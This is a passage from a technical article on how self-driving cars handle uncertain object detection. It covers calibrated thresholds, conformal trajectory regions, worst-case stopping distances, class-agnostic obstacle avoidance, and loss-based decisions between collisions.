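To control this trade-off, Taylor and colleagues propose choosing λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object, and keeping each box whose probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 21, the cut-off is about 4.5%, the same as the braking threshold in the earlier example. Their proposal therefore also depends on calibrated probabilities, although they plan to add a conformal limit.

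Conformal methods can also put regions around an object's future positions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, Chugh and Dorn (2026) aim for a chosen average coverage at each moment of a five-second forecast. This is weaker than covering the whole path at that rate, because if five regions, one per second, each contain the vehicle 90% of the time, all five might contain it only half the time. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues object that the method needs a separate set of data, which is often impractical for recorded paths, and that resizing the regions afterwards does not improve the underlying forecast.

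### Planning for the worst case

A planner can avoid relying on probabilities by always leaving itself room to stop. Taş and Stiller's planner has such a rule for objects that may not exist. In general, a car at speed v with a reaction time t and a braking rate b needs a distance of

v · t + v² / (2b)

At 50 km/h, with half a second to react and braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 19 metres to stop. The safety envelope is the space the car must keep free to stay within limits such as this stopping distance. An overconfident classifier can't shrink it, as long as the detector reports the object and the road has the assumed grip.

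It is hard to decide what the worst case includes. Anyone on the pavement could step out at the last moment. To be able to stop within 5 metres, the car would have to slow to about 21 km/h for every person it passed. Designers therefore need to assume limits on what others will do, such as how fast someone can enter the road. Those limits depend on the class, just as forecasts do. A car that applies the most cautious limits to everything will slow down unnecessarily for posts. Relaxing the limits for objects labelled "post" avoids this, but makes the car rely on the classifier again.

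### Avoiding anything solid

A car can also treat every solid obstacle as something to avoid, without identifying it. This is the best approach for the mattress, because the car only needs to know that something is in the way. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) outlines the road surface and looks for gaps in it, which may be obstacles of any kind. The car can also use an object's observed movement, which was the best evidence in the Tempe crash, without classifying the object.

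But a plastic bag can look solid, and the car may brake hard for it unnecessarily. The road-gap method uses an image classifier to check the regions it finds, so it still relies on classes to reduce false alarms. Some dangers also aren't solid obstacles, and a rule of this kind would not have kept Waymo's car out of the flooded road in April 2026.

### Decisions that still need class probabilities

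A still object gives no movement to extrapolate, so the car has to estimate from its class whether it will move. Suppose something at the kerb has a 97% probability of being a post and 3% of being a child, and one child in five would step out. The chance of someone entering the road is 0.6%, above the 0.33% at which the car should slow down. If the classifier wrongly gave "child" only 0.5%, the car would calculate a 0.1% chance and keep its speed. A system that avoids any solid obstacle, whatever its class, wouldn't help until the child was already in the road.

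Class probabilities also matter when the car can't avoid a collision and has to choose what to hit. Suppose it can either continue into an object that is probably an empty box or swerve into an unoccupied parked car. If the loss is 1,000 for hitting a person, 40 for hitting the parked car and 0 for hitting the box, the car should swerve when the probability that the object is a person is above 4%. It can't make this choice using a rule that treats all solid objects alike. Given a predicted probability of 4.1% for a person, it would swerve, but if the true rates are those of the night and day example, swerving is right only at night.
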